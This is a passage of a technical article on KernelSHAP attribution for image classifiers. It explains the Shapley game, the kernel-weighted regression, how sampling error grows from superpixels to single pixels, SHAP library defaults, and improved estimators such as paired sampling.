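# Scaling KernelSHAP to images: why its estimates degrade and what superpixels change

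## KernelSHAP on an image: the game, the regression and a worked example

KernelSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution, a number for how much that part raised or lowered the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as one of a family of methods named SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations"). KernelSHAP needs no access to the model's internals. It runs the model on many partly masked copies of the input and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. If the copies cover every way of masking the input, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a group's joint payoff among its members.

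A table with a dozen columns has 4,096 possible maskings, and a computer can try them all. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, which is too many to try every masking. With any practical number of model runs, the estimates for single pixels are noisy or the regression has no unique solution. People usually deal with this by grouping neighbouring pixels into superpixels and giving each group one attribution. Whether this works depends on how close the estimate comes to the true Shapley value and, separately, on whether the true value is a useful or faithful account of the model. Coarser groups make the estimates more accurate, but they also change the values being estimated.

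### The image as a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a payoff to every subset of them. An image classifier defines such a game for one image and one class, say "dog". The n players are the units that will receive attributions, which can be pixels, the cells of a square grid, or irregular superpixels. A coalition S is a set of players that stay visible while some fill covers the rest of the image. The value function v(S) is the classifier's score for "dog" on that masked image.

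*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses a typical set-up. Its score v(S) is the logit, the raw number a network computes for a class before converting its outputs into probabilities, so v(S) can be negative. The class stays fixed across all coalitions, even when the classifier would give the masked image another label. Explaining another class, such as "cat", for the same photograph is a different game, and a region that counts for one class may count against the other.

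The two most important coalitions are the full one, whose value v(all) is the score of the intact image, and the empty one, whose value v(none) is the score of the fill alone. The attributions sum to v(all) − v(none).

### The fill is part of the question

An ordinary classifier cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so masking means replacing them with something else, such as black, grey, the average colour of the region or a blurred copy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. They distinguish three versions. The single-reference version uses one fixed fill, the marginal version averages the output over fills drawn from a reference distribution, and the conditional version averages it over fills that the data make plausible given the visible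 pixels. The marginal and conditional versions agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out that in the original method Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation but proposed an estimator that computes the marginal one.

A bad fill can distort a classifier's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a fine-tuned classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. This skew is systematic and affects any attribution method that learns from masked images. In the experiments of *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out pixels made the explanations from LIME, a close relative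 of KernelSHAP, indistinguishable from random ones.

Changing v can help here, but drawing more samples cannot. If the tumour region on its own gets a low score because the black surroundings push the classifier towards "healthy", a million coalitions will give very precise estimates that still reflect that low score. Sridhar and colleagues change v by refitting a small linear correction on the model's outputs for masked images. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches called tokens, so one can instead drop the tokens of the hidden patches. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, compares six ways of making a player absent under KernelSHAP and favours blocking attention to the hidden tokens, because "black pixels still carry information".

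### The Shapley value

Once v is fixed, the remaining problem is how to share out v(all) − v(none). A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in value when it joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This depends on who is already there. A dog's ear may add a lot to a picture that shows nothing else and very little to one that already shows the rest of the head. The Shapley value averages over all these situations:

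$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \left[ \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{s}} \sum_{|S|=s,\; i \notin S} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big) \right]$$

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The inner sum runs over all coalitions of size s without player i, and the binomial coefficient counts those coalitions. So the formula averages player i's marginal contributions within each coalition size, then averages the results over all sizes, weighting each size equally. Equivalently, we could reveal the players one at a time, record how much the score changes when player i appears, and average that change over all possible orders.

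Lloyd Shapley proved in the early 1950s that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions sum to v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two players that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same attribution.
- **Null player:** a player that never changes the value gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a game is the sum of two games, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

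People often cite this uniqueness as the reason to prefer SHAP over other methods. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that there are many ways to turn a prediction into a game and that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". This slightly overstates the problem, because the theorem does single out one division for a stated fill and set of players. But the axioms don't help someone choose between two heatmaps made with different fills. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by how each one removes features, which model behaviour it analyses and how it summarises each feature's influence. Shapley's theorem applies only to the summary, while the fill is part of how features are removed.

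### The same values from a regression

The formula needs v for every coalition, 2ⁿ of them. KernelSHAP rests on a second route to the same numbers, which lends itself better to sampling. Approximate the game by an additive one, in which each visible player simply adds its own fixed amount to v(none), and choose the amounts by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Big(v(\text{none}) + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$$

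with weights

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

These weights are the Shapley kernel. With them, the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values. Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published the equivalence in 1988, in a volume on econometrics. Lundberg and Lee arrived at it while looking for the right weights for LIME, found the earlier formulation as they were preparing their paper, and built KernelSHAP on it. (Their kernel has an extra factor n − 1, which changes nothing about the solution.)

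The kernel weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, because s or n − s is zero, so the fit must be exact at those two points. This is where the constraint comes from. Among the other coalitions, the kernel gives the most weight to those that are nearly empty or nearly full. On a grid of 49 cells, the coalitions with one visible cell together carry 12.5 times the total weight of those with 24.

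The regression makes better use of model runs than the original formula because every masked image helps estimate all n attributions, while each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in the formula helps estimate only player i's. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, say that KernelSHAP reuses coalitions for all players more effectively than methods that split the formula into separate sums.

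The algorithm, in the form that Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give it, runs as follows.

1. Choose the players, the fill and the class. Run the model on the intact image and on the fully masked one to get v(all) and v(none).
2. Draw a coalition. First draw its size s between 1 and n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), and then pick s players at random. The binomial coefficient in the kernel has dropped out because there are that many coalitions of size s to share the probability.
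3. Mask everything outside the coalition, run the model and record v(S).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of m masked images runs out. Many implementations also evaluate the complement of each coalition, a trick known as paired sampling.
5. Write each coalition as a vector z of n ones and zeros, one for each visible or hidden player. Average the matrices zzᵀ over the sample to get A, and average the vectors z(v(S) − v(none)) to get b.
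6. Solve for the attributions:

$$\hat\phi = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{T}A^{-1}b - v(\text{all}) + v(\text{none})}{\mathbf{1}^{T}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

In the last formula, **1** is a vector of ones. A⁻¹b is the ordinary least-squares solution, and the rest of the formula corrects it so that the attributions have the required sum. The kernel does not appear in steps 5 and 6 because step 2 already accounts for it by drawing coalitions with a high weight more often, so each draw can count equally.

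### Three regions, worked by hand

Suppose we cut a photograph of a dog on a lawn into three regions: the head (1), the body (2) and the grass (3). The classifier's scores for "dog" below are invented, but they show a common pattern, in which regions together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

| Visible regions | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
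| Score v | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The head adds 0.2 to an empty picture, 0.5 when only the body is present, 0.3 when only the grass is present, and 0.7 when both are. The formula averages 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.4, then averages 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 to get the head's Shapley value, 0.433. The other regions' values are calculated the same way.

| Region | Joins none | Joins one other (average) | Joins both others | Shapley value |
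|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, head | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.433 |
| 2, body | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.283 |
| 3, grass | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.083 |

The three values add up to 0.8, as efficiency requires.

Now the regression. With three players the kernel is 1/6 for coalitions of one region and also 1/6 for coalitions of two, so the weights cancel and it is enough to minimise a plain sum of six squares. The constraint φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 0.8 simplifies it further. The coalition of body and grass, for example, contributes (φ₂ + φ₃ − 0.1)², and since φ₂ + φ₃ = 0.8 − φ₁, this equals (φ₁ − 0.7)². Rewriting all three pairs in this way leaves

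(φ₁ − 0.2)² + (φ₁ − 0.7)² + (φ₂ − 0.1)² + (φ₂ − 0.5)² + φ₃² + (φ₃ − 0.2)².

Without the constraint, each attribution would be halfway between its two targets, at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. These add up to 0.85, which is 0.05 too much. The sum of squares has the same curvature in all three attributions, so the correction that increases it least subtracts a third of the excess, 0.0167, from each. This gives 0.433, 0.283 and 0.083 again.

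These values are correct, but the additive game they define fits v poorly. Its predictions are wrong for all six coalitions. For example, it predicts 0.433 for the head alone, where the classifier gives 0.2, and 0.717 for head and body, where the classifier gives 0.6. The part of v that no additive game can reproduce is called the linear residual. It exists because the regions interact. Head and body score 0.6 together, but their separate scores add up to only 0.3.

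The misses balance out when the regression uses all six coalitions, but they may not when it uses a sample. Suppose the budget allows only two coalitions and the draw is "head" and "head and body". With the constraint, this gives three equations for three unknowns, and the solution is 0.2 for the head, 0.4 for the body and 0.2 for the grass, which ranks the body above the head. If the draw is "head and grass" and "body and grass" instead, the solution is 0.7, 0.5 and −0.4, and the grass seems to count heavily against "dog". Both regressions fit their data perfectly and the classifier is deterministic, so the whole error comes from which coalitions were sampled. In a purely additive game, either draw would have given the right answer.

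### How LIME differs

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) a year before KernelSHAP. LIME also hides superpixels at random, runs the model and fits a linear regression. It differs from KernelSHAP in which masked images it generates and how it weights them, and it doesn't constrain the sum of the coefficients.

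*What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default method for images, which generates 1,000 images by independently hiding each superpixel with probability 1/2, then weights each image by its closeness to the original. If t is the fraction of superpixels hidden, the weight is exp(−8(1 − √(1 − t))²). An image with a tenth of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden gets 0.02. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so it gives the same weight to an image with one tenth hidden as to one with nine tenths hidden.

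LIME's use of coin tosses to choose which cells to show matters as much as the weights. On a grid of 49 cells, about 95% of LIME's images show between 18 and 31 cells. About 23% of KernelSHAP's draws are images that show or hide exactly one cell, which LIME would almost never generate.

On the three regions above, a very long LIME run would sample all eight coalitions equally often and give coefficients of about 0.56, 0.39 and 0.13. The ranking is the same as before, but the coefficients add up to 1.08 instead of 0.8, and the regression has an intercept of −0.34 although the fully masked image scores 0. Lundberg and Lee regard such mismatches as a defect, and show that heuristic weights like LIME's must violate either the sum property or a consistency condition, under which a player's attribution cannot fall when its contributions rise. A more charitable reading is that LIME describes how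 the model behaves near the intact image, which is a reasonable goal but a different one from computing Shapley values.

Both methods can explain a prediction only in terms of the regions they mask. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain that prediction, since all are equally sepia.

### From three regions to 50,176 pixels

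Many image classifiers take an input of 224 by 224 pixels. With one player per pixel, n is 50,176. Using grid cells as players reduces n to 196 for a 14 by 14 grid, where each cell is 16 by 16 pixels, and to 49 for a 7 by 7 grid, where each cell is 32 by 32. Superpixels that follow colour and edges give another set of players. Each of these choices defines a different game. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about physical simulations in *OperatorSHAP*, where choosing a grid fixes the set of players.

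| Players | n | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of a 7 by 7 grid | 49 | about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cells of a 14 by 14 grid | 196 | about 10⁵⁹ |
| Single pixels | 50,176 | a number with 15,105 digits |

Even the coarsest of these games is too large to compute exactly for an arbitrary model. At 1,000 masked images a second, the 49 cells would take almost 18,000 years. All of these games therefore require sampling, and the samples used in practice are small. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* used 1,000 coalitions per explanation in its comparison of fills. That would be about 20 masked images per cell on the 7 by 7 grid and five per cell on the 14 by 14 grid. For single pixels, it would be one masked image for every 50 unknowns, so the matrix A in the last step of the algorithm would have no inverse.

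## Mathematical analysis of how sampling error grows with the number of features

KernelSHAP's trouble with pixels starts when it fits its regression to a sample of coalitions. The regression over all coalitions is as stable as a regression can be. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but this does not make the regression's columns collinear. The columns record only which players are visible, and the algorithm draws them at random, whatever the image shows. Two pixels from the same blue sky therefore have columns as different as any other two.

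### The full regression is perfectly conditioned

How much a regression amplifies errors in its data depends on its Gram matrix, which here is

$$M = \sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\, z z^{T},$$

where z is the vector of ones and zeros for coalition S. (The matrix A in the algorithm is an estimate of M from the sample, up to a constant factor.) M determines the curvature of the sum of squares. If the curvature is steep in one direction and almost flat in another, a small error in v can move the attributions a long way along the flat direction. The condition number, which is the steepest curvature divided by the flattest, measures this danger. Its best possible value is 1.

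The diagonal entry for player i adds up the weights of all coalitions that contain i, and the entry for players i and j adds up the weights of those that contain both. The difference between the two is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. There are $\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ of these at size s, so

$$M_{ii} - M_{ij} = \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} \frac{\binom{n-2}{s-1}}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)} = \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

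The factors s and n − s in the kernel cancel, so every coalition size contributes the same amount. By symmetry, all off-diagonal entries of M equal some number c, which gives M = I/n + c**11**ᵀ.

The term with c matters only in the direction **1**, in which all attributions rise or fall together. The constraint on the sum of the attributions already fixes their overall level, so the regression has nothing to determine in that direction. Projecting it out with P = I − **11**ᵀ/n leaves

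$$PMP = \frac{1}{n}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}}{n}\right).$$

The equal curvature in the three-region example holds for any number of players. The curvature is 1/n in every direction the constraint allows, so the condition number is always 1. Musco and Witter prove this as a lemma, and *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) rescales the problem so that the matrix becomes the identity.

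Without the constraint, the condition number of M is about 170 for 49 cells and about 520,000 for 50,176 pixels. These large values come entirely from the direction **1**, where they do no harm.

### Too few equations

With n players and one constraint, the regression has n − 1 unknowns, so a sample loses this stability completely if it provides fewer than n − 1 independent equations.

Each coalition supplies one equation, but a coalition and its complement supply the same one. After the projection, the vector for a coalition of size s is z − (s/n)**1**. The vector for its complement is (**1** − z) − ((n − s)/n)**1**, which is the same vector with the opposite sign. The second model run therefore provides another measurement of a quantity that the first run has already measured. Least squares averages the two measurements:

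$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(v(S) - v(\text{none})\big) + \big(v(\text{all}) - v(S^{c})\big)\Big]$$

Here Sᶜ is the complement of S. The first bracket is the value of the players in S on their own, and the second is the value lost when they are removed from the full image.

In the three-region example, the head alone scores 0.2, and body and grass together score 0.1. This pair gives the head an estimate of ½(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.45. The body alone scores 0.1, and head and grass together score 0.3, which gives the body ½(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.30. The estimates must sum to 0.8, which leaves 0.05 for the grass. These estimates took four model runs and are close to the true values of 0.433, 0.283 and 0.083. After the first pair alone, the head's estimate would still be 0.45, but any split of the remaining 0.35 between body and grass would fit.

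With paired sampling, m evaluations give at most m/2 independent equations. A unique solution therefore requires at least 96 masked images for 49 cells, 390 for 196 cells and 100,350 for single pixels. A budget of 1,000 is well above the minimum for either grid, but for single pixels it gives at most 500 equations for 50,175 unknowns.

Unpaired sampling needs only half as many runs as paired sampling in principle, but random draws repeat. On the 7 by 7 grid, a sample of 48 draws includes about 11 that show or hide exactly one cell. Two of these probably concern the same cell, in which case the sample gives fewer than 48 independent equations.

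This failure comes from having too few independent equations, not from noise. *Shapley Values (2025)*, a paper on paired sampling, notes that for an additive game the KernelSHAP estimate is exact as soon as the sampled matrix has rank n − 1. An additive game on 49 cells therefore needs 48 independent equations, because with only 47, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well.

### How software picks one of the solutions

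Software usually returns a heatmap even when the data do not determine a unique one, because the solver adds a rule for choosing among the possible solutions. Part of the heatmap then comes from that rule.

One common rule is to take the solution with the smallest sum of squared attributions, known as the minimum-norm solution. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, mentioned in the release notes of the R package kernelshap, produces this solution. With only the first pair from the example, the rule splits the undetermined 0.35 evenly, giving 0.175 each to the body and the grass, although nothing in the classifier's scores indicates that the two are equal.

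For pixels, the rule flattens almost the whole map. Suppose the game is additive, so there is no noise. Relabelling the players doesn't change the sampling scheme, so on average the sampled equations constrain all directions equally. The minimum-norm solution therefore keeps, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of each player's deviation from an even share, where k is the number of independent equations. With 500 equations and 50,175 unknowns, the fraction is 1%. A pixel whose true attribution is 0.01 above the average would appear, on average, 0.0001 above it. Repeating the run with new random masks is a poor test for this flattening, because two such maps are typically about seven times closer to each other than either is to the true map.

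Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared attributions to the misfit. This always gives a unique solution, but it also shifts the attributions that the data determine. Adding the sum of squares, with a multiplier of 1, to the two squared errors from the first pair lowers the head's attribution from 0.45 to 0.371. A larger multiplier would bring the attributions of all three regions closer to an equal share of 0.267.

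The lasso penalises the sum of absolute attributions instead and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable if only a few players matter. But the lasso penalty doesn't determine the attributions in the example. They must sum to 0.8, so as long as none is negative, their absolute values also sum to 0.8, and the penalty is the same whether the whole 0.35 goes to the body or to the grass.

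SHAP, the Python library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, defaults to what its documentation calls a "debiased lasso", which selects players with the lasso penalty and then fits the selected ones without it. The option `l1_reg` controls the selection. Before version 0.47.0 its default was "auto", which used a statistical criterion (AIC) to choose the number of players whenever the run covered less than 20% of all coalitions. At the library's default budget of 2n + 2,048 model runs, this applied to any game with 14 or more players. Since version 0.47.0 the default has been `num_features(10)`, which selects ten players regardless of the total. The documentation still gives this default, and the newest version listed in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, from May 2026.

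Running the library on 49 superpixels without changing this setting therefore gives at least 39 zeros, which result from the selection and are not estimates of those regions' Shapley values. The values of the ten selected regions must also add up to the entire sum. If the evidence were spread evenly over the 49 cells, with 0.0163 in each, the selected ones would average 0.08, about five times too high. On 196 cells they would be about 20 times too high. Switching the selection off restores the plain regression. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page, which documents an implementation built on the same library, lists 0 and False as the values that do this. Two image experiments with "KernelSHAP at default settings" may also have used different estimators, depending on the version.

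### Noise against a shrinking signal

Once there are enough equations, the error comes from interactions between players. The linear residual r(S) is the amount by which v(S) − v(none) differs from the sum of the true Shapley values of the players in S, and σ is the root mean square of r(S) over KernelSHAP's random draws.

Two facts from the lemma give the size of the error. The kernel weights of all coalitions add up to

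$$\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{s(n-s)} = \frac{2H}{n}, \qquad H = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

H is a harmonic number, and it grows about as fast as the logarithm of n. KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, so the average of the projected matrix over the draws is PMP divided by this total, or P/(2H). Its inverse, in the directions that matter, is multiplication by 2H. If the sample is large enough for its own matrix to be close to this average, the error of the estimate is

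$$\hat\phi - \phi \approx \frac{2H}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Big(z_k - \frac{s_k}{n}\mathbf{1}\Big)\, r(S_k).$$

The expected value of each term is zero, because the true Shapley values are the best additive fit. The variance of the sum therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m. If the size of the residual is unrelated to the coalition, the covariance matrix of the errors comes to (2Hσ²/m)P. The diagonal entries of P are almost 1, so

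$$\text{typical error per player} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2H}{m}}.$$

The number of players affects this formula only through H, which rises from 4.5 for 49 cells to 11.4 for 50,176 pixels. At the same σ and m, a pixel's estimate is therefore only about 1.6 times as noisy as a cell's. But the attributions must sum to v(all) − v(none), so their mean is that total divided by n. The mean attribution for pixels is about a thousandth of that for cells.

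The table uses the total of 0.8 from the example, a residual σ of 0.1 and the SHAP library's default budget. The value of σ is a mild assumption, since σ is 0.19 in the three-region game.

| Players | n | m = 2n + 2,048 | Typical error | Mean attribution | Error ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, 7 by 7 | 49 | 2,146 | 0.0064 | 0.0163 | 0.39 |
| Cells, 14 by 14 | 196 | 2,440 | 0.0069 | 0.0041 | 1.7 |
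| Single pixels | 50,176 | 102,400 | 0.0015 | 0.000016 | 94 |

On the coarse grid, the average cell's attribution is only somewhat larger than the sampling error, and on the finer grid it is no larger. For pixels, the much larger budget makes the absolute error smaller than for either grid, but the error is still 94 times the mean attribution.

The approximation assumes that coalitions are drawn independently, that the size of the residual does not depend on the coalition, and that the budget m is well above n.

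The last one clearly fails for pixels. The default budget for n players is 2n + 2,048 samples, so with pairing it gives n + 1,024 equations for n − 1 unknowns. This leaves 1,025 spare equations whether there are 49 players or 50,176. In a regression with Gaussian columns, having so few spare equations would multiply the variance by about 1 + n/1,024. This factor is 1.05 for 49 cells and 1.2 for 196, which hardly matters. For pixels, with 51,200 equations for 50,175 unknowns, it is 50, and the typical error rises about sevenfold to 0.011. The columns here are zeros and ones, so this is a rough guide, but the 94 in the table is clearly too optimistic.

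The effect of violating the assumption about the residual is easier to bound. A coalition of size s contributes to the total squared error in proportion to s(n − s) times its squared residual, so a residual on a half-covered image counts far more than the same residual on an image with one visible cell. In the worst case, the whole residual is in the half-covered images, and the typical error is 1.5 times the table's value for 49 cells, 1.7 times for 196 and 2.4 times for pixels. If the residual is mostly in nearly empty and nearly full images, the table overstates the error, possibly by a lot.

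Pairing breaks the independence of the draws. If the residuals of a coalition and its complement are unrelated, the formula still holds, because there are half as many equations and each averages two residuals, one with its sign flipped. If the two residuals are similar, they largely cancel, and the error is smaller. In the three-region game, the additive fit overshoots the classifier's score for "head" by 0.233 and its score for "body and grass" by 0.267. The pair's combined equation is off by 0.017. The other two pairs are off by the same amount, so pairing removes more than 90% of the typical residual in this game.

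### How fast the budget has to grow

Suppose we want the typical error to be at most a fraction t of the mean attribution. Solving the formula for m gives

$$m \ge 2H\left(\frac{\sigma\, n}{t\,\big(v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})\big)}\right)^{2},$$

which grows like n² log n. With the same total and σ as before, keeping the error to a quarter of the mean takes about 5,400 masked images for 49 cells and 112,000 for 196. Four times as many cells need 21 times as many model runs. Single pixels would need about 14 billion, which at 1,000 images a second takes more than five months for one explanation.

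A sampling budget that grows only in proportion to n supplies enough equations, but the error relative to the mean still grows like the square root of n log n. This applies to the SHAP library's default budget once n is large.

The analysis so far takes the mean attribution as the target, which is right if the evidence is spread over the whole image. Often, though, a few players carry nearly all of it. If there are k of them, each gets about 1/k of the total regardless of n, so n² in the requirement becomes k², and m has to grow only like k² log n, provided it also stays well above n. For example, if ten of the 196 cells share the full 0.8 equally, each has an attribution of 0.08, nearly 12 times the typical error in the table. KernelSHAP would pick them out easily at the default budget, but its ranking of the other 186 would be noise. Selecting ten players also makes sense for this kind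 of image.

Concentration helps much less with pixels, because even a small object can contain many of them. A dog that covers a tenth of the image has about 5,000 pixels. Splitting the 0.8 equally among them gives each 0.00016, about a ninth of the error in the table, even before the correction for having so few spare equations.

### What experiments show about bias and variance

The approximation assumes that KernelSHAP's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average to zero. When Covert and Lee published their analysis in 2020, nobody had proved this. They could show that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but not that they are unbiased, because the algorithm multiplies the inverse of one random quantity, A, by another, b.

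They therefore measured it by explaining a single prediction on a census income dataset 250 times and splitting the mean squared error into variance and squared bias. Nearly all of it was variance, and the same was true for other predictions and two more datasets. The variance also fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so halving the root mean squared error takes four times as many model runs.

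This result concerns tabular data and regressions with a unique solution. It doesn't apply to 1,000 masked images of 50,176 pixels, where the minimum-norm solution shrinks each deviation by 99% on average. The resulting error is almost all bias.

Covert and Lee also built an unbiased version. Because the probabilities of the draws are known, it can calculate the exact expected value of A and use the sample only for b. On their four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy. The original needs fewer because its regression reproduces the additive part of v exactly from any sample of full rank, so only the linear residual creates noise. Combining an exact A with a sampled b loses this property, so all of v contributes to the noise, including the additive part.

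They had more success with paired sampling, which cut the number of model evaluations that KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 9 on average. The reduction ranged from a factor of 2.5 for a logistic regression on a cancer dataset with 100 genes to almost 14 on credit data. For their unbiased estimator, they proved that pairing reduces the variance of every attribution in any game, even after counting the extra model runs. They couldn't derive a comparable result for the original KernelSHAP estimator.

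Musco and Witter provide separate evidence that the linear residual drives the error. Every regression-based method they tested gave less accurate estimates when the best additive fit reproduced the game less well.

### Bounds for a finite sample

Two papers from 2025 analyze this more rigorously. *Shapley Values* shows that KernelSHAP's errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, and checks the result on a four-player game using only full-rank samples. The theorem applies in the limit of very large samples, and image budgets are far from that limit.

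Chen and colleagues prove a bound that holds at finite budgets, by their account the first for KernelSHAP. It states that the total error, measured as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true attributions, is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\delta\varepsilon^{2}} + \eta\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right).$$

γ is a weighted sum of the squared linear residuals, in which half-covered images get the most weight. It is zero for an additive game. If the residual is unrelated to the coalition, γ equals 2H(n − 1)σ², and the first term implies the same dependence on m, σ and H as the approximation above. Because this term contains the factor 1/δ, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. The factor comes from Markov's inequality, which is very general and tends to give loose bounds.

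The second term specifies how far m must exceed n. For KernelSHAP's way of drawing coalitions, η is at most nH/2. With δ at 5% and the constant factor left out, the term is about 750 for 49 cells, 4,700 for 196 cells and 4 million for single pixels. The default budget for single pixels is about a fortieth of that last figure. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a smaller sample may still work, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

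The same framework covers estimators that, like Covert and Lee's unbiased version, skip the sampled matrix and average the data directly. For these, γ depends on more than the linear residual. In tests on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, with decision trees whose exact Shapley values are computable, regression was more accurate for the same number of samples, and its lead grew with the number of features. It also took longer to compute. (The probabilities for drawing coalitions affect γ as well, which is where leverage-score sampling comes in.)

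As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, users can't calculate the bound for their own model. It depends on the residuals of all coalitions, and anyone who knew those would already have the exact Shapley values.

### Deciding when to stop

In practice, one has to estimate the error from the run itself. Covert and Lee propose computing several independent estimates from small batches of the sample, measuring their variance, and scaling it down to the full sample. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation among the features is below a fraction t, for example 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attribution. Because the variance falls in proportion to 1/m, the same measurements also give a forecast of the total number of samples needed. In their tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and improved as samples accumulated. The R package kernelshap similarly keeps sampling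 until the standard errors are small enough.

If the attributions of the 49 cells in the table run from 0 to 0.1, the typical error of 0.0064 is 6.4% of that range. Reducing it to 1% would take about 89,000 masked images, 42 times the default budget. Many users would accept an error of 6%, which is small enough to find the most important cells.

With single pixels, each batch in the check needs enough equations to determine its own solution, which takes at least 100,350 masked images with pairing. Below that, the spread between batches mostly reflects the solver's rule for choosing a solution, and the variance may not fall as 1/m. A loose threshold is also risky, because the gap between the highest and lowest estimates is partly noise. Among 50,176 estimates of pure noise, the extremes typically lie eight or nine standard deviations apart, so a map with no signal would pass at a threshold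 of 15%.

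## Proved guarantees for improved sampling and regression

At a fixed budget, there are two ways to reduce the error σ√(2H/m). Paired sampling and Leverage SHAP choose the coalitions better. PolySHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP fit a model richer than an additive game, which shrinks the residual σ. All of these methods estimate the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP, so their guarantees concern only the accuracy of the estimate.

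### Paired sampling and the odd part of the game

Pairing works because the Shapley value depends only on how much a coalition's score differs from its complement's. Any value function splits into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

If the visible and hidden players swap places, the odd part changes sign and the even part stays the same.

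To see that the even part drops out, write the Shapley value as a single sum over coalitions. A coalition of size s that contains player i has the weight $1/\big(s\binom{n}{s}\big)$, and one without player i has the weight $-1/\big((n-s)\binom{n}{s}\big)$. If S contains i, its complement has n − s members and does not contain i, so its weight is the same as that of S with the opposite sign. This gives

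$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{s\binom{n}{s}}.$$

In the three-region game, the head's four differences are 0.1 (head against body and grass), 0.6 (head and body against grass), 0.2 (head and grass against body) and 0.8 (all three regions against none). Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, they again sum to 0.433. Raising the scores of "head" and "body and grass" by the same amount would leave all three attributions unchanged.

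Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove this and show what it means for the regression. For any fitted function g, the squared errors of a pair separate:

$$\big(v(S)-g(S)\big)^2 + \big(v(S^c)-g(S^c)\big)^2 = 2\big(v_{\text{odd}}(S)-g_{\text{odd}}(S)\big)^2 + 2\big(v_{\text{even}}(S)-g_{\text{even}}(S)\big)^2$$

If g is additive and has the required sum, g(S) + g(Sᶜ) always equals v(none) + v(all). The even term is therefore the same for all possible attributions and doesn't affect the fit. Without pairing, most sampled coalitions appear without their complements, and the even part of v adds noise. In the three-region game, the additive fit's errors on "head" and its complement, "body and grass", have an even part of 0.25 and an odd part of only 0.017.

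Pairing also removes all error from interactions between two players. Such an interaction adds a multiple of z_j z_k to the score, where z_j is 1 if player j is visible and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the complement's term leaves

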